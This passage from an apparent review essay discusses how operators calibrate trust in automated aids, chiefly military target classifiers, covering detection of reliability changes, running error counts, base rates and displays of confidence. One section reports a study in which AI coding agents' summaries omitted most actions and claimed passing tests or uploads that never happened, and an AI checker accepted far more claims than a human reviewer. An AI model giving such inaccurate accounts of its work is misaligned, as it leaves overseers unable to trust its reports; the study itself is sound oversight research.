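People also tend to make up their minds early if they can choose when to stop watching. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), 20 students watched a robot arm in virtual reality sort objects into two bins, one object every four seconds. The robot chose the right bin 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Students pressed a button when they felt they understood how reliable it was, and the reliability then either changed to another of these levels or stayed the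 same. They pressed a second button when they noticed a change and a third once they were confident of the new level, then said whether reliability had gone up or down. They could also answer that nothing had changed.

Students reached their final judgment after a median of five to seven objects, depending on the condition. They correctly judged 67% of 50-point changes and 48% of 25-point changes. When nothing had changed, they were right 36% of the time, little better than picking one of the three answers at random. They reported large changes no faster than small ones.

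Furuya and colleagues compare students with a rule that just counts successes. When the robot improves from 50% to 75%, it will sort at least four of the next six objects correctly 83% of the time, yet students recognised this improvement only half of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the students, because four or more successes in six also occur 34% of the time if the robot is still at 50%, so the rule would raise many false alarms. Reliability did change in most of the conditions, so it was sensible to expect a change, but the instructions were to wait until confident, and six objects are too few for much confidence about anything except a very large change. Students who watched for longer were right more often.

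### How trust lags behind

An operator who suspects that a system has changed still has to adjust their trust by the right amount. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) tracked this adjustment in 98 participants over 300 trials. In each trial, participants saw a pattern of coloured squares for just over a second and decided whether it contained more blue or more orange, with a recommendation from an automated aid. For 45 participants, the aid's accuracy started at 100% and fell by ten percentage points after every 50 trials, ending at 50%. For the other 53, it rose from 50% to 100%. Participants knew that the aid's accuracy might vary from place to place in the task's story, but nobody told them whether an answer was right. They rated their trust every ten trials.

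Trust in the deteriorating aid did fall, but only after a delay. Trust in the improving aid fell too, even as its accuracy doubled, and it did not rise over the final 50 trials, when every recommendation was correct. In a second experiment, 49 people used an aid that started at 70% and reached 100% by the fourth block of 50 trials. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off. Boredom is therefore not a sufficient explanation of the decline in the first experiment. A more likely one is that an aid no better than a coin toss taught people to disregard it, although the researchers did not assign participants at random between the 50% and 70% starts. (What this implies for the order in which operators should meet a system's functions is a separate question.)

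The ratings recorded agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system", so they show the direction of the lag but not its size in percentage points. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) used a better measure, students' estimates of the probability that an automated aid's next classification would be correct. The students classified ships with the aid and learned the right answer after each one, before giving their estimate. In one experiment the aid's accuracy switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. In another it started at 90%, fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships, then returned to 90%.

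Even with immediate feedback, participants' estimates did not match the aid's true reliability at the start. A period of low reliability also lowered their later estimates after the aid had recovered. In a related experiment that the same group published in *Human Factors* in 2023, the aid was right 90% of the time for some participants and 60% for others during the first 40 ships, then 75% for everyone. Participants' estimates moved towards 75% over the next 80 ships but did not reach it. An operator can thus over-trust a system for a while after it deteriorates and under-trust it after it is fixed.

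The delta rule, a standard model of learning, is a step-by-step version of the first-order equation for trust, and it shows why some lag is unavoidable:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. If α is 0.1, the estimate moves halfway to a new level of accuracy after about seven outcomes. But the estimate also varies by chance, typically by about seven points either way for a system that is consistently 90% accurate. Reducing α to 0.02 cuts this variation to three points, but the estimate then takes about 34 outcomes to move halfway. An operator who wants to notice changes quickly must accept more false impressions of change.

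People seem to get around this partly by using two learning rates. The model that best described participants' estimates across the ship experiments has a slow learner and a fast one, and uses the fast one when their estimates differ by enough. This works well when accuracy drops from 95% to 55%, but less well when it slides from 95% to 90%, because the two estimates will seldom be far enough apart. Participants differed widely, and some participants' estimates showed no sign of learning.

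*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that, in a memory task with 40 trials, an automation failure reduced participants' trust more if the final outcome was bad. A skilled operator who catches and corrects the system's mistakes may therefore lower their trust too little, since the mistakes are equally good evidence about the system whether or not they cause harm.

### How many checked outcomes it takes

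Suppose that a system has been right 95% of the time and its accuracy falls to 90%. A perfectly attentive statistician would need a surprisingly large number of outcomes to notice. The usual formula is

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the new one. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, in a test that looks only for a fall, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. With 0.95 and 0.90 the answer is about 150 checked outcomes. Among 150 outcomes one would expect seven or eight errors before the fall and 15 after it.

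If someone checks only one engagement in ten, chosen at random, it takes 1,500 engagements to collect those 150 outcomes. By then the system will have made about 150 errors, compared with 75 if its accuracy had not changed. The formula also assumes that the old accuracy is known exactly. If it has to be estimated, and the samples from before and after the fall are the same size, each sample needs about 340 outcomes.

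A small fall in accuracy is much harder to detect than a large one. Detecting a fall from 95% to 93% takes roughly 820 checked outcomes, while detecting one from 95% to 80% takes fewer than 30. An attentive crew with good feedback might well notice a collapse unaided, but it has little chance of noticing a slow decline, so blaming the crew afterwards for complacency would be unjust.

An operator who never learns the outcome can still notice how often the system disagrees with their own judgment, but this is much weaker evidence than outcomes would be. If there are two possible labels, the operator is right 80% of the time, and the two make their errors independently, they will agree on 77% of cases when the system's accuracy is 95%, and on 74% when it is 90%. A five-point fall in accuracy therefore lowers agreement by only three points, which takes about 1,250 cases to detect. If the operator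 is only guessing, they will agree half of the time whatever the system's accuracy. Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust followed reliability more closely when participants were more confident of their own ability. This is consistent with people judging the aid against themselves when they have no feedback, although confidence is only a rough guide to skill.

Automation bias makes even this check less useful. An operator who looks at the system's label first and then finds reasons for it will agree with the system more often, and will keep agreeing after the system becomes less accurate.

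### A running error count

A computer can do most of the monitoring, since the difficulty lies largely in keeping count. The British statistician E. S. Page published a suitable method in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It keeps a running score, called a cumulative sum, which rises with every error and drops a little with every correct output but never goes below zero. An alarm sounds when the score crosses a threshold.

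If a system should be right 95% of the time and a fall to 90% would be worth catching, a running score could add 13 points for each error and subtract one for each correct output. At 95% accuracy, the score falls by an average of 0.3 points per output, so it keeps returning to zero. At 90%, it rises by an average of 0.4 points per output and eventually reaches any threshold. With the threshold at 60 points, a false alarm will occur about once in 1,500 checked outputs, and a fall to 90% will set off the alarm after about 120 outputs on average. A fall to 70% will set it off after about 20.

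This count is not much faster than the fixed sample of 150 at detecting a small fall, but nobody has to guess when the fall began, and it catches a sudden collapse early. It also applies one standard throughout, whereas participants in the phone-screen experiment differed widely in their readiness to report. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and a lower one catches a decline sooner but produces more false alarms. The human monitors faced the same trade-off, but with the count a commander can see what it is. The alarm could also direct operators to the system's recent record. Tan and colleagues recommend that interfaces summarise performance history so that people can recognise a pattern in scattered errors.

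The running count needs checked outputs, and measures that a computer can calculate on its own may not be a safe substitute. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports experiments on language models, including the older GPT-4o-mini, that became less accurate when they worked from a long dialogue history. In a replay of completed sessions, automatic scores for the quality of the replies rose as accuracy fell. The replies had become more alike and remained coherent, so an alarm set to detect falling quality would not have gone off. A measure of consistency did fall, from 0.79 to 0.64, but only long after most of the accuracy had been lost.

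Software can also compare incoming images with the classifier's training images. This should reveal fog or a damaged sensor, which make the images look different. It may also flag harmless changes, such as a new season, and will probably miss a good decoy, because decoys are designed to look like real targets.

### When nobody confirms the outcome

In the ship experiments a computer supplied the right answer within seconds. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people who received the right answers could adjust their reliance on a chatbot to its accuracy over a few interactions. It adds that outside the laboratory such feedback may come late, depend on many other causes, or never come. The same is true in combat, where the feedback may also be false.

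Detecting a fall in accuracy can take so long that the warning is of little use. If a force carries out 50 engagements a day and checks one in ten, the 1,500 engagements needed to detect a fall from 95% to 90% would take 30 days. If each result takes two weeks to arrive, operators would rely on the outdated 95% figure for about six weeks. An enemy that changes its camouflage every month would have changed it again before the fall was detected.

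The confirmed outcomes are also unrepresentative, because analysts examine what was struck. If the software labels a missile launcher as a lorry and the launcher drives away, there is no strike site to inspect and probably no record of the mistake. Examining strikes therefore gives an estimate of the system's precision but very little information about its recall. If an enemy learns to disguise its launchers, the system's recall can fall by half without the strike reports looking any worse.

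Strikes that drew complaints are a biased sample too, and their number rises and falls with journalists' and aid workers' access to the area. Complaints may drop because the system has improved or because journalists and aid workers can no longer get in.

False confirmation is the most damaging of these problems. If analysts recognise only half of the system's errors and count the rest as successes, a system that is right 95% of the time will appear to be right 97.5% of the time, and a fall to 90% will look like a fall to 95%. Detecting that fall takes about 310 checked outcomes instead of 150. Anyone who sees only the 95% figure will believe the system is performing to its original standard.

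A drop in accuracy is harder to detect when the same cause misleads both the software and the analysts who check it. A decoy that looks like a tank to a drone's camera may well look like a destroyed tank to an analyst studying the next day's drone footage. Suppose that analysts caught every error before the decoys appeared and catch half of them afterwards. If true accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, the accuracy the analysts record stays at 95%, and no statistical test on their records will find the change. Detecting it requires checks that draw on a different source, such as people on the ground or a sensor that works on another principle, rather than more checks of the same kind.

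Broader measures of harm are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased after the AI was introduced, and it found no evidence that the AI had reduced that harm. This counts against claims that Maven made strikes more careful, but it does not measure Maven's accuracy, because civilian deaths also depend on how many strikes commanders order, which weapons they choose and how close the targets are to homes. Deaths could therefore fall even while a system was becoming less accurate.

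A military can get quicker and more reliable feedback from cases where it already knows the answer. It could regularly fly a drone over its own vehicles, or run each software update on a stored set of images whose contents analysts have identified from independent evidence. A few hundred such images would be enough to reveal a bad update within hours, and enough test flights would reveal a failing sensor. These tests would not reveal that a new enemy decoy fools the system until someone had captured or recognised one and added it to the tests.

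## Showing the operator how accurate the system is

A military that has checked hundreds of outcomes still has to decide which figure to show the operator. The display could show how often the system was right in tests before fielding, how often it has been right recently in similar conditions, or the software's confidence score for the label now on the screen. These figures could be 95%, 75% and 99% for the same system on the same day, even if all three were calculated correctly.

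### Where each figure comes from

Engineers measure a system's overall accuracy by running it on cases with known answers and counting how many it gets right. The test can include thousands of cases, so chance has little effect on the result, but the result holds only for that mix of cases. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) note in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* that current target classifiers perform poorly in complex, changing surroundings that a training dataset cannot fully capture. If the test images came from the same collection as the training images, the test probably left out the same surroundings and will overstate the system's accuracy in the field.

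Recent verified accuracy in like conditions is calculated from the system's record in use. Someone checks a sample of outputs and files each result with the weather, range, sensor and type of target, and the display retrieves the results that resemble the current case. This is the closest match to what an operator needs to know, but the number of matching cases shrinks quickly as more conditions are specified. Out of 400 checked outputs, perhaps 40 came from fog, and only 12 of those were "hostile" labels. If nine of the 12 were right, the display would show 75%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 91%. Showing "9 of 12 correct" would be better because the operator could see how little evidence there is. Counting all bad weather as "like conditions" would give more cases, but it would mix drizzle with dense fog. In combat, the record also depends on confirmations that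 may be late, unrepresentative or false.

To produce a confidence figure for an output, the classifier typically calculates a score for each possible label and converts the scores into percentages. A confidence of 95% describes how well the image fitted the patterns that the software learned. It is the probability that the label is right only if someone has checked that about 95% of such outputs are correct. If 150 of 200 outputs marked "95%" turn out to be right, engineers can make the display show 75% instead. Showing confidence does not replace checking outcomes, but because confidence changes from one track to the next, it can help the operator decide which labels to check.

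A classifier can be very confident about an unfamiliar image, so the skin-cancer display that Ventura and colleagues used had a separate reliability score, which measured how familiar the image was to the model. In one of their examples, a lesion had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of only 11. An expert might therefore ignore the AI and examine the lesion afresh, but a hurried user may look only at the larger number.

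### When threats are rare

A correct accuracy figure can be badly misleading if most tracks are harmless. Take 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile, and a system that is right on 95% of the hostile tracks and 95% of the others. On average it will produce these labels:

| | Hostile tracks | Other tracks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled hostile | 9.5 | 49.5 | 59 |
| Labelled not hostile | 0.5 | 940.5 | 941 |

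The system is 95% accurate, but only about 16% of its "hostile" labels are right (9.5 out of 59). An operator who has learned the test result and expects "hostile" labels to be right 95% of the time over-trusts them by 79 percentage points. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a system that labelled every track "not hostile" would score 99% while missing every hostile track.

The 16% figure is the system's precision, which many researchers call its positive predictive value. Precision depends on three quantities:

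precision = h × b ÷ [h × b + f × (1 − b)]

where h is the share of hostile tracks that the system catches, f is the share of other tracks that it wrongly labels hostile, and b is the base rate, the share of all tracks that are hostile. With h at 95% and f at 5%, precision is 16% when one track in 100 is hostile, 68% when one in ten is, and 95% when half are. The same software therefore deserves much more trust during a mass attack than on a quiet day. A display that always showed 16% would encourage operators to reject correct warnings during the attack. Somebody has to keep estimating the base rate, and the estimate matters a great deal. If 2% of tracks are hostile instead of 1%, precision rises from 16% to 28%.

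A "hostile" label with a precision of 16% is still useful. It raises the chance that a track is hostile from 1% to 16%, which easily justifies a closer look but is far too low to justify an attack. A "not hostile" label is wrong only about once in 1,900 cases. Because the two labels differ so much in reliability, the operator needs a separate figure for each.

Rare threats distort the system's confidence in the same way. Suppose engineers calibrated it on a test set in which half of the tracks were hostile. A confidence of 95% on that test set means odds of 19 to 1 that the track is hostile. If only one track in 100 is hostile in the field, those odds are 99 times too high. The correct odds are about 0.19 to 1, which is again a probability of 16%. The correction is easy, but it requires knowing how common hostile tracks were in the test set and how common they are now.

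### Combat identification aids

Infantry have a similar problem with devices meant to prevent friendly fire. *Combat Identification (15au)*, a Canadian defence research report (Bryant, 2009), describes a type in which a unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. The device can confirm that a target is a friend but not that it is an enemy, because a target that doesn't reply may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed.

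When a target does not reply, the chance that it is an enemy depends on what share of the people nearby are friendly, even if the device works equally well everywhere. If one transponder in ten fails, no civilians are present and half of the people in the area are friendly, a target that does not reply is an enemy 91% of the time. If nine in ten are friendly, the figure falls to 53%, and a soldier who shoots at every target that does not reply will be shooting at a friend almost half of the time.

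Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether people use such an aid better when they know how reliable it is. Their 24 participants did a simulated identification task without the aid and with versions of it that differed in reliability. Half knew the reliability of each version. The researchers compared each participant's criterion for shooting with an ideal observer's and treated departures from it as over-reliance or under-reliance.

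Participants found it hard to estimate the aid's reliability themselves. According to Bryant's summary, telling them the true figure led them to trust and rely on the aid appropriately. This is fairly direct support for displaying reliability, but the experiment was small, and the researchers knew the aid's exact reliability, which an army in the field cannot know.

In the same experiment, people who believed that the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but their beliefs about its reliability did not correlate closely with their reliance. Bryant takes this to mean that beliefs affect reliance through trust. If so, displaying the system's accuracy could change what operators believe without much effect on what they do. But a chain of moderate correlations would also produce a weak link between belief and reliance. If each step had a correlation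 of 0.5, the correlation between belief and reliance would be only 0.25, and an experiment with 24 people can't reliably detect a correlation below about 0.4.

How the display presents the figure may also matter. A later experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, who published a journal article on the subject in 2011, compared a graphic that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell with a gauge-like display that showed reliability as a proportion. The researchers also varied whether reliability was shown as part of the identification signal or separately. According to Bryant, participants were better at telling friends from enemies with the dimming graphic, and relied on the aid more appropriately when a single signal combined identity and reliability. The combined signal probably helped because a soldier cannot read it without also seeing how reliable it is, but can easily overlook a separate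 gauge.

Experiments with real soldiers and weapons are rare. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police fired M16 rifles in several live-fire scenarios while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. Their identification system was either 100% or 60% reliable. The study varied the system's reliability but not how that reliability was displayed to the soldiers, so it cannot show whether such a display would have helped them.

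### Telling people the false alarm rate

A designer who cannot make a detector more accurate can still choose which errors it makes. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, studied how people respond to that choice. They asked 70 people from a Canadian university to find mines in sonar images of the seabed, with and without software that drew a rectangle around anything it took for a mine. Half of the images contained one. The software had two settings, which were equally accurate overall:

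| | Low false alarm setting | High false alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines found | 39 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| False alarms | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Overall accuracy | 83% | 83% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 87% | 79% |
| The same share if one image in 100 held a mine | 6% | 4% |

The last row is a calculation, not part of the experiment. It shows how much the experiment's conditions favored the software, since a real search covers a lot of empty seabed.

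Every participant used both settings, but only one group knew which was in use and what false alarm rate to expect. On a questionnaire, that group reported more trust in the software. It was also about equally willing to report a mine under both settings, while the uninformed group became more willing to report one when the software raised more alarms. Mines were equally common throughout, so there was no good reason for this shift. Knocton and colleagues suggest that the shift may be a form of automation bias, and that knowing the false alarm rate protected the informed group from it.

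The information did not significantly improve anyone's ability to find mines. Participants averaged 84% correct in their second block of images without the software, and 81% and 82% in the blocks with it. By then they were about as good as the software, and two equally good detectors whose errors are independent should together be right about 92% of the time. Some images are hard for everyone, so real errors overlap and the possible gain is smaller, but the participants achieved none of it. The informed group trusted the software more but did not perform significantly better with it. A questionnaire score also cannot show whether their extra trust was justified.

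The experiment also shows how easily a false alarm rate can mislead. According to the published script, participants heard that the software would raise a false alarm on 24% or 12% of trials. Those were the rates for images that contained no mine, and the rates across all trials were 12% and 6%. If a careful team can state such a rate with the wrong denominator, a crew in a hurry could easily misread one. Knocton and colleagues recommend that future studies try showing precision, which they think may calibrate reliance better. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, so it is closer to what an operator looking at an alarm wants to know.

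These participants were novices who could mistake a false alarm for a real mine, whereas a trained sonar operator would probably spot more of the software's errors. But expertise may not be enough to calibrate trust. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that experienced participants in an undersea threat detection task still detected targets well when tired, while their trust and their metacognition (the ability to tell when one's own judgments are right) declined. The paper suggests adding the system's confidence to the simple visual cue that participants saw, but did not test this.

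### Confidence that changes from case to case

The best evidence for displaying the system's confidence comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. A neural network helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the others saw a continuously updated display of its confidence.

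Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it was not working. This result is stronger than most in this field because the participants were experts on a realistic task, and the display improved both their calibration and their flying. The benefit of reversing a wrong decision would not carry over to a decision to attack, because a pilot can feel the aircraft respond and correct the mistake, while an operator usually cannot undo a missile launch. It might carry over to earlier steps, such as moving a sensor or asking for a second source.

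In a less realistic experiment, showing confidence had a drawback. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each, followed by an aid's rating of its confidence that the image contained a hidden target. The ratings of 75%, 50% and 25% were accurate, as targets were present in exactly those shares of the trials. The students' answers followed the ratings closely, but they also gave more false alarms when the ratings were higher. The table gives the results for the clearer images, and its last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

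| Aid's confidence | Students who answered "target" | False alarm rate | Correct answers | Correct answers using only the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77% | 63% | 70% | 75% |
| 50% | 52% | 40% | 62% | 50% |
| 25% | 34% | 26% | 70% | 75% |

Spain and Bliss compare the rise in false alarms to automation bias, but some of the rise was sensible, because weaker evidence is enough to report a target when three images in four contain one. More worryingly, the last two columns show that when the rating was 75% or 25%, the students would have been right more often if they had ignored the image and always given the likelier answer. The image and the rating were both useful, but the students combined them badly. They apparently treated 75% as a reason to say "target" about three-quarters of the time, which is a common mistake in guessing tasks. A display may therefore need to recommend how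 to use the number, particularly when one kind of error is much more serious than the other.

The aid's description also affected how students responded to its rating. Some were told that the aid was an advanced system with superior test scores, and others that it was obsolete. With blurrier images and a confidence of 75%, they reported a target in 85% of trials with the "advanced" aid and 74% with the "obsolete" one. Targets were equally common in both cases, so the description should have made no difference. A weapon's reputation could influence a crew in the same way, even if the crew has an accurate figure.

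Other research on giving people more information about a system has had mixed results. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* lists several studies in which reliability information helped, including one where people did better on a memory task when the aid showed its uncertainty. In another, people relied more on a mobile device when it showed reliability information, but that helps only if they had relied on it too little. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* describes a target recognition study in which greater transparency produced the best performance with a reliable assistant and the worst with an unreliable one. Perhaps the extra information made the unreliable assistant more persuasive, which is the most serious risk of a confidence display.

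### Warnings and map labels

Designers can describe a system's weaknesses instead of giving operators a number. Ventura and colleagues tested this by varying the introduction people received before judging the skin-cancer AI. One group saw no examples of its predictions. Other groups saw confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each. A final group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image of a lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction.

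The warning had a small and inconsistent effect on people's judgments of individual cases compared with giving no examples. It had no reliable effect on their overall trust after adjusting for pre-existing differences. It made no difference whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions, and people did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. The warning may have been too general to use. Someone who knows that blurring can change a verdict still does not know whether it has changed the current one. A message that appears only when the current image is blurred might work better, but the study did not test this.

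Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of 15 cases a participant received explained an average of 31% of the variation in the gap between their case-by-case trust and the AI's performance, and the introductions explained only another 3%. But much of the 31% may result from how the gap is calculated. The AI was right more often in some sets than in others, so the gap would have varied between sets even if everyone had given every case the same trust rating. The set of cases explained about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introductions about 5%. Experience therefore seems to have had a modest effect too, at least over 15 cases.

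Military researchers have concentrated on where to put the information. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) tested two designs for a tactical map on which software marks possible targets. One permanently showed a label with the probability that an identification was right, and the other showed a dot that users had to hover over to get the details. The permanent labels gave users a better grasp of the situation and ensured that they read all of the probabilities. However, few people took part, and a user could correctly recall that an identification had a 70% chance of being right and still treat it as certain. Permanent labels may also work less well with forty possible targets on the map than with a handful.

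The next step may be to show the figures in a soldier's headset. Gardony and colleagues describe a display that would mark whether a person is a threat and estimate the algorithm's uncertainty. They also warn that imperfect target recognition can increase false alarms and narrow soldiers' attention to whatever the software has marked. *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability* (Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh, 2026) argues that explanations people study afterwards are poorly suited to urgent work, and favours measuring reliability and showing it in real time. A headset may have room for only one symbol and one number, so the choice of number matters even more than on a map.

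### Why the system should not report on itself

For any accuracy figure the display shows, someone other than the system has to decide which outputs were right. A drone that confirmed its hits with its own camera and classifier would probably count strikes on decoys as successes, so its "verified" accuracy would mostly measure how often the classifier gave the same answer before and after a strike.

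AI agents make this problem more common because they report on their own work. When an agent finishes a programming task, the developer usually reads the agent's summary and may not look at much else. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with automatic logs of the agents' actions in 5,115 real programming sessions. On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the logged actions. A language model that had to reconstruct the types of action from the summary alone scored about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match.

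A summary can reasonably leave things out, since listing every file the agent opened would make it as tedious as the log. Half of the sessions had 59 or more actions, while a typical summary made four claims. But a reader cannot tell from the summary whether it left out something important. Summaries were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later had to change or remove the agent's code. The further an agent had strayed from its original plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done, so a supervisor gets the least faithful account when the work has not gone as expected.

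Some of the claims also lacked support. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log showed only that it had searched the test files. Another reported uploading its changes when it had only checked their status. The agents may have "believed" these statements, in whatever sense applies to them, but a developer who trusted the first report would have relied on tests that never ran.

Having another AI check agents' claims did not reliably catch the unsupported ones. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model and a person judge the same 99 claims using the same logs. The model judged 66 of the claims to be supported, while the person judged only 36 to be. An accuracy figure based on the model's verdicts would therefore have been almost twice as high as one based on the person's. The model came from the same family as most of the agents, which may have made it lenient. The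 sample was not representative, so these figures cannot be used to estimate how often agents make unsupported claims in general.

The study covers only programming, and mostly one company's software, but its practical advice would suit other systems too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing the log and the plan alongside the summary, and marking any claimed result for which the log contains no action that could have verified it. "All tests pass" would then carry a warning if no test had run. A log can show that a test ran, but not whether the test was good. For a targeting system, the equivalent would be to mark every confirmed hit with the source of the confirmation, and to exclude from the accuracy figure any hit confirmed only by the weapon's own sensor.

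## Showing the operator's confidence beside the system's accuracy

An operator can read on a screen that targeting software has been right 75% of the time in fog and still act as if it were right 95% of the time. A display that shows only the software's accuracy does not reveal this. A combined display would also record how accurate the operator expects the software to be, show that figure beside the software's past accuracy, and flag a large difference. Some of the data this would need is already collected. According to *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, naval operators who search sonar images of the seabed for threats have to log a confidence rating with each detection, and the ratings affect what the navy sends to confirm or neutralise the threat.

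Those ratings describe the operators' confidence in their own judgment, so they should not be compared with the software's accuracy. An operator with 90% self-confidence who supervises software that is right 75% of the time may be overconfident, or may be better at the task than the software. Only the operator's own results can show which. The display therefore needs to show the operator's trust in the software beside the software's verified accuracy. If it also includes self-confidence, that needs to appear beside the operator's own accuracy.

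### How the display would work

Suppose an operator supervises software that labels radar tracks, and fog is coming in. The operator first estimates how many of the next 20 "hostile" labels in fog will be right, and answers 18, or 90%. The operator has to answer before seeing the software's record, because copying it would be easiest, and before anyone knows the outcomes, because they can influence the answer. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 75 participants rated their trust at the end of each trial, and their ratings depended partly on how the trial had turned out. There was weaker evidence that trust fell more after an automation failure when the participant had got the answer right alone.

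A computer then retrieves the verified outcomes of similar cases. Suppose analysts have checked 40 of the software's "hostile" labels in fog and found 30 correct. The display shows the operator's 90% confidence next to the software's 75% accuracy, along with the count of 30 out of 40 and the plausible range of accuracy given so few cases, about 60% to 86%. It should also show how much the operator's estimates vary. An operator whose last ten estimates for fog all fell between 85% and 95% has a settled opinion, while one whose estimates ranged from 50% to 100% may be guessing.

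The gap here is 15 percentage points of over-trust, and someone has to decide how large a gap the display should flag. If it flags over-trust of more than ten points, an operator who correctly expects the software to be right 90% of the time will still be flagged by chance about 11% of the time when the record covers only 12 cases, and less than 2% of the time when it covers 40. A better rule would also require the operator's estimate to lie outside the plausible range for the software's accuracy. The display would then flag an operator who expects 90% when the record is 30 out of 40, but not when it is 9 out of 12, because the plausible range for 9 out of 12 reaches 91%. With so few cases, the display should show that the evidence is insufficient, or the operator may take the lack of a flag as a sign of good calibration.

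A flag also has to lead to a specific action. An operator who over-trusts the software might have to check another sensor, or get a colleague to look, before acting on any "hostile" label in fog. An operator who under-trusts it could review some correct labels that they recently rejected. Commanders need to settle these responses in advance, because an operator who learns in the middle of an attack that their trust is 15 points too high cannot do much with that information alone.

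### Experiments with feedback

Nobody seems to have tested this whole sequence. In the closest experiment, *Feedback on system or operator performance* (Sarter and Lu, 2019) gave ten people feedback on the automation's performance during a target identification task, and another ten feedback on their own. Four scenarios varied how much the automation's reliability changed and for how long. People who saw feedback on the automation adjusted their view of its reliability faster, especially when the changes were large and long-lasting. The type of feedback made no difference to trust ratings or performance.

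This is modest support for half of the combined display. The display is meant to correct perceived reliability, so the result for trust ratings matters less than it may seem. The result for performance is more discouraging, but with ten people per group, the experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it was very large, about 1.3 standard deviations. Each group received only one kind of feedback, so the experiment did not compare either kind with no feedback, or test the two together as a combined display would show them.

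A larger experiment had a similar result. In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, a report for the US Air Force, Shaw (2022) had 161 students supervise four simulated drones that labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy. The students could look at a photograph of each vehicle for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. For some students all four drones were always right, and for others one was right only 70% of the time. Half of the students learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every response.

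Without this information, students who had one unreliable drone rated all four about equally trustworthy and checked the photographs about equally often for each. The unreliable drone had lowered their trust in the good ones. Informed students rated the unreliable drone lower than the others, so their trust had better resolution. But they identified only slightly more targets correctly, and Shaw concluded that the improvement in trust had not led to better performance. These students had exact figures and an easy pattern to remember, with three perfect drones and one poor one. A crew with rougher figures for a dozen combinations of weather and range would probably benefit less.

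Feedback had the opposite pattern of effects in a third experiment. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, asked 80 students to judge from the lengths of bars on a screen whether a product was faulty. The students first worked alone and then with an aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. Half of them learned after every decision whether they had been right. The table gives the published sensitivity scores as percentages, assuming that students did not favor either answer.

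| | Aid right 90% of the time | Aid right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 81% | 81% |
| With the aid, no feedback | 84% | 79% |
| With the aid and feedback | 89% | 79% |
| Always following the aid | 90% | 70% |

Feedback helped students make much better use of the good aid but did not change how much they said they trusted it. It did not help students with the poor aid, who kept following some of its bad advice and did slightly worse than they had alone. One possible reason is that students learned only whether their final decision was right. To discover that the aid was worse than they were, they would have had to keep separate tallies of its results and their own. Before the main session, students' confidence in themselves was about as high as their trust in the 90% aid, although it was clearly better than they were. A display showing 81% for the student and 90% for the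 aid would have corrected that directly, and Wiczorek and Meyer recommend telling operators how competent they and the aid each are.

Wiczorek and Meyer doubt, however, that wrong beliefs were the main problem. They suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate, and so feel obliged both to use some of its advice and to contribute something themselves. If so, showing people both accuracy figures may not be enough, and they will also need a rule about who decides which cases. Wiczorek and Meyer would let a person and an aid share a task only if the two use different evidence or judge in different ways. Otherwise, they would give the task to whichever is better at it.

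The accuracy of both aids stayed constant throughout this experiment. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines the same question for automation whose reliability changes, which is closer to what operators face. Feedback may be particularly important when a system improves. When Rittenberg and colleagues gave people an aid whose accuracy rose from 50% to 100%, trust in it kept falling. *Most people dont trust automation and it gets worse*, a researcher's account of that experiment, suggests that the lack of direct feedback on performance contributed to the decline. An up-to-date accuracy figure would at least give people who had given up on the aid a reason to reconsider it.

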